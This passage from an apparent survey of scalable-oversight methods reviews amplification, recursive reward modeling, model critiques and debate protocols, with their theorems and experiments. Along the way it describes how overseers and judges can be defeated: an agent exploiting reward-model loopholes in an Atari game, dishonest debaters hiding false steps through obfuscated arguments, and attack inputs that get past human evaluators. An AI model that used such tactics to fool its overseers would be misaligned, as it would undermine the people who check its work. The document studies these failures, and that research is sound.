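Measurements on language models suggest that shared errors are common. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates. On three of its four data sets, the errors in two answers to the same question had a correlation of about 0.9 when both answers came from the same model, and about 0.6 when they came from different models. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation.

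*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), some unanimous mistakes came from shared conventions. For example, all four models gave an energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more strongly correlated.

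In amplification, voting among several copies of H′ would work especially poorly, because they all learned from records of the same person. Checking answers by a different method from the one that produced them is more promising. Aksu shows that a check multiplies the odds of an answer being right by the rate at which it passes right answers, divided by the rate at which it passes wrong ones. If these rates are 95% and 5%, odds of 99 to 1 become 1,881 to 1, and 100 steps all succeed about 95% of the time. But if the checker shares the misconception that produced a wrong answer, it passes that answer as readily as a right one, and the check doesn't improve the odds.

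### Making an unreliable overseer more reliable

In informal proposals from 2016, Christiano distinguished random failures from consistent ones. He was mainly concerned with whether agents stay corrigible, meaning honest, helpful and willing to have their mistakes corrected, but much of his reasoning also applies to accuracy.

Reliability amplification deals with random failures. Three agents discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals to approve. If each agent fails with a small probability ε, the probability that two fail at once is only about 3ε². A single failure is more common, with a probability of about 3ε. Choosing a proposal at random would then pick the bad one a third of the time, so the group would fail about as often as a single agent. The vote helps only if the two good agents can recognise good proposals better than chance.

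This is harder than voting on the answer to a sum, because many questions have more than one good answer. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. If the agents can't tell which answers are good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. A bad agent that is much more capable than the others may also persuade them to approve its proposal.

Christiano noted that reinforcement learning already tolerates some random error. If an overseer who gives rewards between 0 and 1 fails 1% of the time, the expected reward for any action changes by at most 0.01, so a very harmful action still scores badly. This limit doesn't hold if the overseer always misjudges certain actions.

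Voting has the same limit. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes a clever argument that persuades a person to sabotage the group. The same argument would persuade ten copies of that person. Christiano calls such inputs attacks, and security amplification is the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than its members.

The proposed solution is to break every query into pieces so simple that none can contain an attack, and never to show anyone the whole query. To measure simplicity, Christiano imagines a broad random process that generates queries, and the simpler queries are the ones it produces more often. "When did this happen?" is simpler than "Did this cause the Great Depression?" because it comes up while answering many different questions.

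The person would then have to be reliable only on a core of simple queries, and developers could test this. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random queries would contain no attack, but not that 10³⁰ would contain none. If a test of 100 million queries finds no attack, the attack rate is very probably below three in 100 million. With a rate that low, attacks would make up at most 3% of queries in real use, provided no query is more than a million times as likely there as in the test. If some queries could be a billion times as likely, the test would put no useful limit on the attack rate.

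Some abilities would be lost when the work is split up. A person who translates from French often can't explain how, and nobody can translate a sentence well without seeing all of it. Christiano accepts that the group would lose such skills and might have to consult a dictionary or an outside expert instead. It is an open question whether people limited to simple queries could still solve arbitrarily hard problems together.

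### Objections to amplification

In a 2018 post, *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that iterated amplification was doomed. The largest award went to Wei Dai for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Corrigibility, like translation, may depend on an understanding that people can't break into parts.

Another prize went to a commenter, eric_langlois, who argued that protecting the members may not protect the group. A group that can answer general questions can probably also carry out any computation, so an attacker could write an input that makes the group run a harmful program while each member sees only an innocent step. Hackers do something similar when they chain together harmless fragments of existing code. One reply is that security amplification only has to make such inputs very hard to find. But William Saunders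 added that members who see so little are also less able to notice an attack.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also objected that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. If thousands of decent people each carry out one operation of a computer program, none of them may know what the program does, and their decency doesn't affect it. Christiano replied that the argument for amplification doesn't depend on such a guarantee. He said that harm comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and that the plan is to start with agents that don't do these and combine them without introducing any. He agreed that well-meaning agents might introduce harmful optimisation by accident. The remaining disagreement was largely about how far people can divide up thinking, which Christiano hoped to settle with experiments.

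Yudkowsky also objected that nothing outside the loop corrects its errors. He imagined a network that plays Go a little better when it runs for longer. Repeatedly training it to imitate the results of its own longer runs might not keep improving its play, because no step checks who wins. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than a person who thinks for an arbitrarily long time, but expected such a person to reach good enough answers eventually. This reply extends the reliable-judge assumption to periods of reflection too long for any experiment to reproduce.

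Yudkowsky also asked how closely a model would have to imitate people. A model that people can't tell apart from a human may still differ in dangerous ways. Christiano did not expect perfect imitation, but hoped for models that make many mistakes but not dangerous ones, with a more capable overseer inspecting their reasoning. Christiano agreed that this was a hard problem, and that the approach would probably fail if it couldn't be solved.

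### Amplification compared with debate

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and in theory the two are about equally powerful. Debate with ideal players and recursion of polynomial depth can solve the same class of problems, PSPACE. Recursion of this depth stays within PSPACE because a computer can work through an enormous tree of subquestions one branch at a time, keeping only the current branch in memory.

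Debate relies on lies being harder to tell than to refute, and amplification relies on them being harder to tell than to expose through questions. In amplification, a human asks the questions as well as judging the answers. In the code review example, a debater who knows that production runs a different library version can point this out, but in amplification the human has to think to ask about it.

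Debate can also be shorter than amplification. To find the best of about a thousand holiday destinations, one debater names a place and the other names a better one if it exists. Amplification needs something like a knockout tournament with ten rounds. If each comparison is wrong 1% of the time at random, the best destination has about a 90% chance of winning all ten.

The tournament is less vulnerable than debate to some systematic errors, though. If the judge wrongly prefers one particular place to the best one, the opponent in a debate can name that place and win. In the tournament, the mistake matters only if the two places are compared.

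Irving and colleagues suggest training the questioner to expose inconsistencies in the answers, so that no person would need to know what to ask. But a questioner rewarded through the judge's verdicts also has an incentive to look for the judge's mistakes, as a debater does. X could have a similar incentive. Christiano and colleagues expect that in many important applications, X would learn to maximise a reward based on the amplified person's judgments instead of imitating that person's answers. X would then gain from any answer that the person overrates despite the assistants' help, as in recursive reward modeling.

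## Recursive reward modeling: a judge helped by earlier models

### The proposal and its two assumptions

In recursive reward modeling, Leike and colleagues let the user give several kinds of feedback, such as saying which of two attempts is better. A reward model learns to predict this feedback and serves as the scheme's simulated judge.

A₁ is the first agent trained on the reward model's scores. At each later step k, the previous agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate the work of the new agent Aₖ. For example, Aₖ₋₁ might summarise data, solve a small part of the problem or inspect the inner workings of Aₖ. Helping to evaluate a task is different from performing it, so an agent that finds plot holes in novels doesn't have to be able to write a novel. Leike and colleagues describe the scheme as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation.

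They state two assumptions:

1. A reward model can learn what the user wants accurately enough.
2. For many tasks, evaluating the outcome is easier than producing it.

Recursive reward modeling depends on the reliable-judge assumption because the reward model's judgments determine the reward. The assumption fails if the reward model predicts the user's feedback badly, or if it predicts the feedback accurately but the feedback doesn't reflect what the user wants. Leike and colleagues mostly address the first problem. They point out that machine learning systems have learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when given enough labelled examples. But people label cats and dogs almost perfectly, whereas recursive reward modeling is meant for tasks where the labels are in doubt.

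The second assumption, that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, gives a reason to expect good labels, but it doesn't show that evaluation is easy enough for the user to do well. Refereeing a physics paper, for example, is easier than writing one but still too hard for most people. Leike and colleagues also note that the assumption can fail when the outcome is just "yes" or "no", because checking it can take as much work as answering the question. They argue that evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation. This works only if the user can tell a sound explanation from one that is merely convincing.

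### The induction

Leike and colleagues compare their argument for the whole hierarchy to a proof by induction, in which a statement holds for the first case and each case implies the next. Applied to the judge, the argument has four steps:

1. An unaided person judges the first task correctly. This is the base case.
2. Suppose that the person, with the help available at level k, judges the work of Aₖ correctly.
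3. The reward model then learns these judgments, and Aₖ learns to do what they reward.
4. With the help of Aₖ, the person judges the work of Aₖ₊₁ correctly, and the argument returns to step 2.

The base case is the easiest to test, because simple tasks often have known answers. It fails if people share a misconception about the simple tasks too. Step 3 fails if the reward model or the agent generalises badly from the person's feedback. Step 4 fails if the help is wrong or incomplete, or if the person trusts it too much or too little.

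Each level relies on the same person's judgment twice, first to train the helper and then to interpret its help. A person with a blind spot can therefore reward a helper for ignoring a flaw and later accept its report that there is no flaw. At higher levels, the person also does a smaller share of the evaluation, and so has fewer chances to notice the flaw.

### Three helpers and a research paper

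Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. Suppose the paper reports that a new fertiliser raises wheat yields by 12%. The user can't evaluate the paper alone but has three helpers. One repeats the statistical analysis, another searches for earlier studies, and the third compares the paper's claims with its results. The user trained all three on small cases that a person could check. None of them finds a problem, so the user approves the paper.

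But the fertiliser killed the crop on 15 of the 100 treated plots, and the author excluded these as failed measurements. The other 85 plots yielded 12% more than untreated ones. If no untreated crop died, the fertiliser reduced the average yield by about 5%. A statistics helper that also discards plots without a harvest will get 12% again. The author and the helper could easily both have this habit, since Leike and colleagues expect that the agents may share parameters or even be copies of one agent. They may also have learned it from the same user, who approved of discarding such plots in the small cases.

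The user may also leave out a check. If nobody looks at how the author chose the treated plots, the user could miss that they were closer to a river and that water may explain part of the difference. Leike and colleagues warn that when an evaluation neglects some aspect, an agent may optimise that aspect in an undesirable direction. They suggest that one agent could propose the list of checks and another could point out what is missing. This helps only if the second agent identifies a check that the first missed.

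A reward model trained on papers about field trials may also give meaningless scores to papers about crop simulations, and an agent can learn to seek out such errors. Leike and colleagues show this in an Atari game, where a new agent trained against a finished reward model earned rising scores from the model while its true game score plummeted. They recommend collecting feedback throughout training, so that the user can correct the reward model when the agent finds a loophole. A user can see when an Atari game is going badly, but would depend on the helpers to notice problems with the fertiliser paper.

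The agent that wrote the paper may then help judge a national farming plan and again discard failed harvests. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow from level to level or training can reduce them, for instance with ensembles of agents or agents trained to look for mistakes.

A simple model, which is not in their paper, shows what this depends on. Suppose that each helper is wrong as often as the judge who trained it, and that each level adds 1% of new errors. If eₖ is the judge's error rate at level k, then

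eₖ₊₁ ≤ a × eₖ + 1%,

where a measures how many of the helpers' errors reach the verdict. With three helpers and a judge who never catches their mistakes, a can be as high as 3, and an initial error rate of 1% can grow to 4%, 13% and 40% over the next three levels. If the judge catches five out of six of these mistakes, a is at most 0.5 and the error rate stays below 2%. The induction therefore requires judges who notice most of their helpers' mistakes. A test that reports only average accuracy with help doesn't measure this.

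### Summarising books

The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says it is too early to rank recursive reward modeling against debate for agents in practical use. Most of the experiments test only one level of help, and several have no independent way to check whether the judges were right.

An early large experiment did use several levels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of these summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Raters compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned from their choices. Reading and summarising a book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

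Above the lowest level, raters compared a summary only with the summaries it was based on, not with the book. They could be right about every comparison and still reward a false account. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. A rater who saw only that summary would have had no reason to doubt it. Wu and colleagues write that access to the original text might have reduced the accumulation of errors, but it would have complicated the task, and their models could read only short texts.

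For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but its average summary was much worse than the average human one. Summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. Raters agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so poor help from the model probably made the judges less reliable.

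The final ratings came from people who knew the books, so they were better informed than the training feedback, but they were still preferences. Wu and colleagues also tested how much correct information the summaries contained by having another model use them to answer questions with known answers. Neither the ratings nor this test measured how often the raters' verdicts during training were right.

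### Critics for summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested how a model's help affects a single judgment. Raters looked for flaws in short summaries, either alone or with eight critiques written by a model. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws and gave the model's summaries lower ratings, an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. These results alone don't show that the critiques improved the raters' judgment, because the raters may have accepted incorrect criticisms.

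Saunders and colleagues therefore asked some people to write summaries with a deliberate flaw, which provided ground truth for at least that flaw. Raters found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without, so even with help they missed it more than half the time. The people who had planted the flaws considered about the same share of criticisms valid in both groups, 71% with help and 73% without. In another experiment, Saunders and colleagues checked a single rater's comparison of two summaries against the combined verdicts of five people. Critiques written by people significantly improved the rater's accuracy, but the gain from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise.

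The same model wrote the summaries and the critiques, so the critic should have known about the same flaws as the writer and had the same gaps in its knowledge. Even when the model could tell that a summary was flawed, it couldn't always explain why. This gap between recognizing flaws and explaining them didn't clearly shrink in larger models. It matters because a judge can't act on a flaw that the helper never describes.

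In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But people can prefer a critique because it is persuasive, even if it is wrong. Human evaluators found that the critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but that they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

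### Critiques of critiques

If judging an answer is easier than giving one, judging a critique may be easier still. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions, so they could compare every verdict with an answer key.

The first experiments used only people. On school mathematics, participants were right 66.3% of the time when they answered alone and 82.5% when they judged two other people's answers. Accuracy rose to 90.6% when they also saw two critiques of those answers, and to 93.8% with another layer of critiques. But each layer adds more people's work, and a majority vote among seven independent answers, which takes about the same effort as the last stage, reached 85.9%. Most of the improvement over a single person therefore came from combining several people's work, though the critiques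 added almost eight percentage points.

Wen and colleagues then gave people answers and critiques from two Qwen2.5 models on questions where the models did better than the participants. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test and model | Model alone | Person alone | Person judging answers | Person judging critiques | Person judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
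| Mathematics, smaller model | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

In all four cases, people who judged the model's answers did better than the model or the person alone. This supports one step of the induction. The evidence for further steps is weaker. Accuracy fell at the last level in three cases, though the changes are small enough to be due to chance.

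Wen and colleagues also excluded every question that a model always answered correctly or always incorrectly, because uniform answers give critics nothing to compare. But this removed the questions with systematic errors, where every answer the judge sees is false.

In a separate experiment without people where both answers were wrong, a Qwen2.5 critic found the right answer only 1.1% of the time and a Gemma 2 critic 13.6%. Two more layers of critiques didn't help, with accuracy at 1.3% and 2.7% respectively. These were small models from 2024, and stronger ones may find the right answer more often.

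### When the helper is wrong

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, directly measured how judges respond to a helper's mistakes. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, each already labelled accurate or inaccurate by careful human raters. An AI fact-checker agreed with these labels 87.7% of the time, and ordinary raters 75.1%. Agreement was highest when the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and people judged the other 280. It reached 89.3% when people worked without help and 91.3% when they saw evidence that the AI had found.

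Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of help on the difficult sentences. Only one significantly improved the raters' average accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed search results and quotations but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters did about as well as they did without help.

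Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. In the simple model of accumulating errors, this form of help would increase *a*. Help that benefits one group of judges may also harm another. After the raters had gained experience, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and a full report with the AI's verdict and confidence reduced it.

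The study's labels are independent of the raters it tested, but they are still human judgments, so a mistake common to careful fact-checkers would count as correct. The AI in the study was also trying to check facts correctly, whereas in recursive reward modeling the agent under evaluation has an incentive to produce work whose flaws neither the helper nor the person will notice.

Help from an AI may also bring judges' ratings closer together. In a small experiment in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference submission using the same AI-written critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. There was no ground truth for the submission's quality, so the closer agreement could mean that the critique was accurate or that it drew everyone's attention to the same points.

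## Doubly-efficient debate: few human judgments, each carrying more weight

Recursive reward modeling gives the judge helpers so that each verdict is better informed, while doubly-efficient debate is designed to need fewer verdicts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed doubly-efficient debate in 2023 to repair the original debate theorem, which let the honest debater use more computing power than any real system has. In their model, an honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge does far less. The dishonest debater may still have unlimited computing power.

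### Why the judge is a black box

Computer scientists already had ways to check a stronger party's work without a second debater. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions one powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that this works for every problem in PSPACE, the class that the original debate theorem covers. The PCP theorem shows that a verifier can test a suitably encoded proof by reading only three randomly chosen bits.

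The proof of IP = PSPACE turns logic into algebra, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes x·y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These expressions agree with the logic at 0 and 1, but they also have values at other numbers. At x = 3 and y = 5, "x and y" is 15. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a verifier that tests a prover's polynomial at a random point will almost certainly detect a false one.

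This method needs a formula for every step. A person can say whether a contract clause is reasonable, but nobody has a formula for that judgment, and the person can't say what the verdict would be at x = 3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both theorems are false for computations that can consult a black box. Competition avoids the problem because Bob only has to recognise a false step and point to it, which doesn't require a formula.

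Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that if a low-degree polynomial described the oracle's answers, one prover would be enough and the verifier would consult the oracle only once. But the verifier would query a random point, which may not correspond to any question a person could answer. The result is more useful for a database, because a computer can extend its entries to a polynomial.

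Treating the judge as a black box also limits what debate can achieve. For a broad class of problems that debaters can break into subclaims, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a lower bound on the resources needed by any protocol that treats human judgment this way, and gives a protocol that matches the bound. Using far fewer resources on these problems would require knowing something about how people judge.

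### Checking one step of a transcript

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The full computation M consists of ordinary-language instructions to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. The judge has to decide whether a flaw is "clear".

In the simplest version, the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. The debate then has three steps:

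1. Alice writes out a complete transcript of M, including the answers she expects the judge to give.
2. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The verifier, a simple program, reads only those entries and repeats the step, putting at most one question to the judge. If the entry is right, Alice wins. If it is wrong, Bob wins.

If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one entry must be wrong, and Bob can find it by running M himself. If all her entries are right, no objection can succeed. The honest debater therefore always wins, as long as an entry counts as right when it matches what the judge would say.

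In the mathematics, Alice and Bob can also consult the oracle, but in practice they predict the judge's answers from what they learned in training, so only the verifier's questions take up human time. After training, no person takes part in the debate, and the user accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

This protocol uses cross-examination, which lets the verifier read selected parts of a transcript and the debaters question separate copies of each other. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so a lie is harder to keep up. Without cross-examination, the debaters find the disputed step by repeatedly halving the computation, as in the prime-counting game, and Alice describes the state of the computation at each midpoint.

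The table gives the exact bounds. T is the number of steps in M, S the memory it uses, and l the length of a question to the judge. K measures how sensitive M is to changes in the judge's answers. O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of".

| Type of debate | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Calls to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, no cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
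| Fixed answers, cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Varying answers, cross-examination | O(K² T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

With fixed answers, the number of calls to the judge doesn't grow with the length of the computation. This remains true if Alice has to devise the research plan herself. In that case, she writes down the plan and a justification for it, and M includes checking both.

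The theorems apply only if a person with enough time could judge every step of the transcript, but an AI system might reason in steps that no person could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* responds that human and machine reasoning are both computations. By the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, so a version of the AI's reasoning in human-sized steps should be only polynomially longer. This could still be far too long. If the length grew with the square of the number of machine steps, a million machine steps would become a trillion human ones. Debaters could avoid writing out every step by breaking the problem down recursively, but this makes obfuscated arguments possible.

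### When the judge's answers vary

People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, and one person may give different answers on different days. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the protocol to a stochastic oracle, which answers each question "yes" with a certain probability. The debaters go through M one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is 1. If the step is a question to the judge, this is her estimate of how often judges would say yes.
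2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole part, so neither can control the result if the other chooses at random.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the entry is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks her probability is wrong. The verifier then asks the judge the same question many times. Bob wins if the share of yes answers is too far from Alice's estimate, and Alice wins if it is close enough.
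5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides the result.

Suppose Alice leaves out a caffeine study and estimates that 75% of raters would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects and about 75% of raters do call the study clearly flawed, Alice wins.

Alice could try to cheat by misstating every probability very slightly. Over T steps, errors of about 1/T each can add up to a large change in the result. To rule this out, the theorem requires M to be K-Lipschitz at the oracle O. For every input x and every other oracle O′,

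|Pr[M with O outputs 1] − Pr[M with O′ outputs 1]| < K × δ,

where δ is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of saying yes to any single question. If K is 2, for example, changing these probabilities by up to one percentage point changes the probability of M's output by less than two points.

Some important tasks have a very large K. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but gained enormous power through a few phrases he wrote into New York's laws. Legislators passed them without noticing their effect. Suppose that M approves a draft law only if the judge approves each of its 1,000 clauses. If the judge's chance of approving each clause falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance of approving the whole law falls to 37%. K is 1,000 here, so K² is a million, and asking about every clause would take fewer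 judgments. In general, the protocol saves human judgments only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

Repeating each question can make M less sensitive. If 21 raters vote on each clause, and would normally all agree, K falls below 5, but M then contains 21,000 questions instead of 1,000.

The published protocol also has large constants. Its verifier asks for 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 answers, about 20 million even for K = 1, because Alice's estimate has to match the judges' answers to within 1/600. The protocol therefore saves human time only if the full computation would need more judgments than that. A wider tolerance would need fewer answers, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean has different constants.

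A single debate also leaves a lot to chance. An honest Alice wins at least 60% of the time when the right answer is yes, and an honest Bob does when it is no. Taking the majority result of 101 debates would raise that minimum to about 98%.

### The noise this covers

The theorem covers raters who disagree and a single rater whose answers vary, but its proof requires every reply to be an independent draw. If raters copy each other, or if all the replies come from one simulated judge with a fixed opinion, 20 million replies may provide little more information than one.

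A small bias on every question is also tolerable. If K is 5 and the judge's probability of saying yes is never more than one percentage point from an ideal judge's, the probability of M's output changes by less than five points. But if the judge is always wrong about even one question, δ is 1. The Lipschitz condition then limits the change to K, which is no constraint when K is 1 or more, because a probability can't change by more than 1.

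A debater who reports the truth can also lose because of such errors. Suppose a caffeine study has a serious flaw, but only one rater in four notices it. Alice should then estimate that 25% of raters will call the study flawed. If she says 100% because she knows the flaw is real, Bob can stop the debate and win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list errors on a subset of questions as an open problem, whether the subset is chosen at random or is arbitrary but limited in size.

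### Reading about 20 bits

A judge can take a long time to answer even one question if it requires a lot of reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* measures debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a verifier must read from the input and the debate to decide correctly. The paper again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Its main theorem is that the problems a verifier can decide by reading O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the computer a polynomially long advice string that may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

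One half of the proof uses cross-examination to check the verifier's own work. By the original debate theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a debate with a polynomial-time verifier. Engineers could build such a verifier as a circuit of m simple logic gates, where m is polynomial in n. Instead of running the circuit, the new protocol makes the debaters argue about it:

1. Alice and Bob hold the original debate.
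2. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the verifier's circuit.
3. Bob either points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or points out that the final output favours him.
4. The new verifier reads Bob's pointer, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. It then checks whether they fit.

Bob's pointer takes log₂ m bits and the check takes three, which adds up to O(log n) because m is polynomial in n. For the other half of the proof, a verifier that reads only O(log n) bits can follow only polynomially many paths, so a table of all the paths is short enough to serve as advice.

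No protocol can do much better. Even if a verifier uses each yes-or-no reading to decide where to look next, 19 readings give it at most 2¹⁹ − 1 places it could look, or about 524,000. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the verifier needs at least 20 readings. Allowing it to make random choices lowers that minimum by at most about three readings.

According to the paper's summary, the verifier reads about 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. Under the paper's formula, the number also depends on the verifier's circuit, and if that circuit has n² gates, the upper bound is 43. That is still tiny, but only three of those bits are evidence about whether Alice told the truth, and the verifier uses the other 40 to find where to look.

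### One answer decides

Reading the address requires no human judgment, and a computer could also check a logic gate. The theorem treats the verifier as a known computation. The paper's open problems include human value oracles and how questions about human values would change the number of queries. In doubly-efficient debate, the disputed entry can already be a question to the judge. The following derivation, which is in neither paper, applies to that case.

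Suppose M puts a million questions to a judge who errs at random 0.5% of the time. Answering them all once, the judge would make about 5,000 mistakes. The debate requires only one of these answers, which is right 99.5% of the time. If five people answer that question independently and the majority decides, the verdict is wrong about once in 800,000 debates. So when errors are random, debate can be much more reliable than having a person work through the full computation.

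Repetition doesn't help if the judge is always wrong about the disputed question. As in the prime-counting game, one such question among the million is enough to make the debate fail if M's result depends on it. Alice can win by writing the false answer to that question and following M correctly everywhere else. If she writes the true answer, Bob can win by challenging it.

If M's result doesn't depend on that question, Alice can still win with the right conclusion, but she has to write the false answer the judge expects. Training therefore rewards a false step even when the conclusion is true.

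Long transcripts can be likely to contain such mistakes even when tests are very unlikely to find them. If each question independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being one the judge always gets wrong, about 63% of million-question transcripts will contain at least one such question. A test of 1,000 random questions will include one only about 0.1% of the time.

### Random checks without an opponent

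Chen and colleagues show that some computations need no opponent, even when the judge is a black box. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the judge's answers change. In their simplest protocol for these computations, a single prover lists every question in M with its answer and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which makes it infeasible to change the list later. The prover then proves that these answers lead M to the claimed result. Standard proof methods work for this step because the answers are already in the list, so nobody has to consult the judge.

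Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the judge those questions. For ε = 1%, this is 200 questions. If more than 1% of the answers on the list are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most about 14%, and repeating the protocol reduces it further.

The judge sees randomly chosen questions, so the prover can't steer the checks toward the judge's weak spots. M's robustness also allows for some systematic errors, although Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle is right. If M tolerates 2% wrong answers, the judge could always be wrong about 1% of the questions on the list, and the prover could lie about another 1%, without changing the result. The judge's error rate has to stay within 1% on the list that the prover actually produces, because a lie early in M can change the later questions.

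Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being correct means little. They suggest achieving it by rephrasing questions or asking several people. Asking several people can't remove a misconception that everyone shares, but rephrasing might if the mistake depends on the wording. They have not tested which realistic tasks are robust enough.

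Some computations can't be verified efficiently with only one prover. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no short proof system can verify all computations that consult a random oracle, even if the verifier can ask questions and the prover's computing power is limited. As Chen and colleagues explain, if the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all. Checking a law of 1,000 clauses for a dangerous phrase is a similar problem. If only one clause contains such a phrase, a random check of 200 clauses would miss it 80% of the time, but an opponent who has found it can point to it. Competition between provers is therefore most useful when a single wrong answer can change the result, which is also when a single systematic error by the judge can do the most harm.

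## Prover-estimator debate: when a correct judge is not enough, and when small errors stay small

Doubly-efficient debate makes Alice write out the whole computation, so Bob can find a mistake by checking it line by line. Recursive debate takes much less work because the debaters expand only the branch they disagree about, but it needs both a reliable judge and a Bob who knows which branch contains the mistake. If Bob doesn't know, Alice can win with a false claim even when the judge answers every question correctly.

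### Debates about physics

The problem came up in debates between people, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019 and describe in *Writeup*. They used short but tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Two debaters who understood the physics argued before a judge who did not, and only one debater defended the correct answer. The researchers wanted judges to pick that answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

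Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, or used a phrase such as "the displacement due to the iceberg" in different senses to defend successive steps. The researchers therefore had debaters split their arguments into short claims and pursue one claim at a time, and they added cross-examination to pin down ambiguous phrases. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports that the researchers also changed the judges, accepting only people who answered all five questions of a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

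This left a harder problem, which came up when Beth Barnes debated both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, it squirts equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where. Better judges would not have helped, because she couldn't point them to the false step.

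### How true answers can support a false claim

Such arguments are easy to construct. Suppose Alice claims that a bridge is safe. Both debaters know from long experience with similar bridges that it isn't. Alice gives two reasons:

1. The builders used the thicker cables.
2. If the builders used the thicker cables, the bridge is safe.

Exactly one of these reasons is false. If the builders used the thicker cables, it is the second, and if they used thinner ones, it is the first. Neither debater knows which cables the builders used, so Bob has to guess which reason to challenge, and he loses if he challenges the true one.

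Alice can split each reason again in much the same way. Barnes and Christiano show how to choose the new claims so that exactly one is false after any number of rounds. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, so if Bob picks among them at random, a perfect judge rules for Alice 99.9% of the time.

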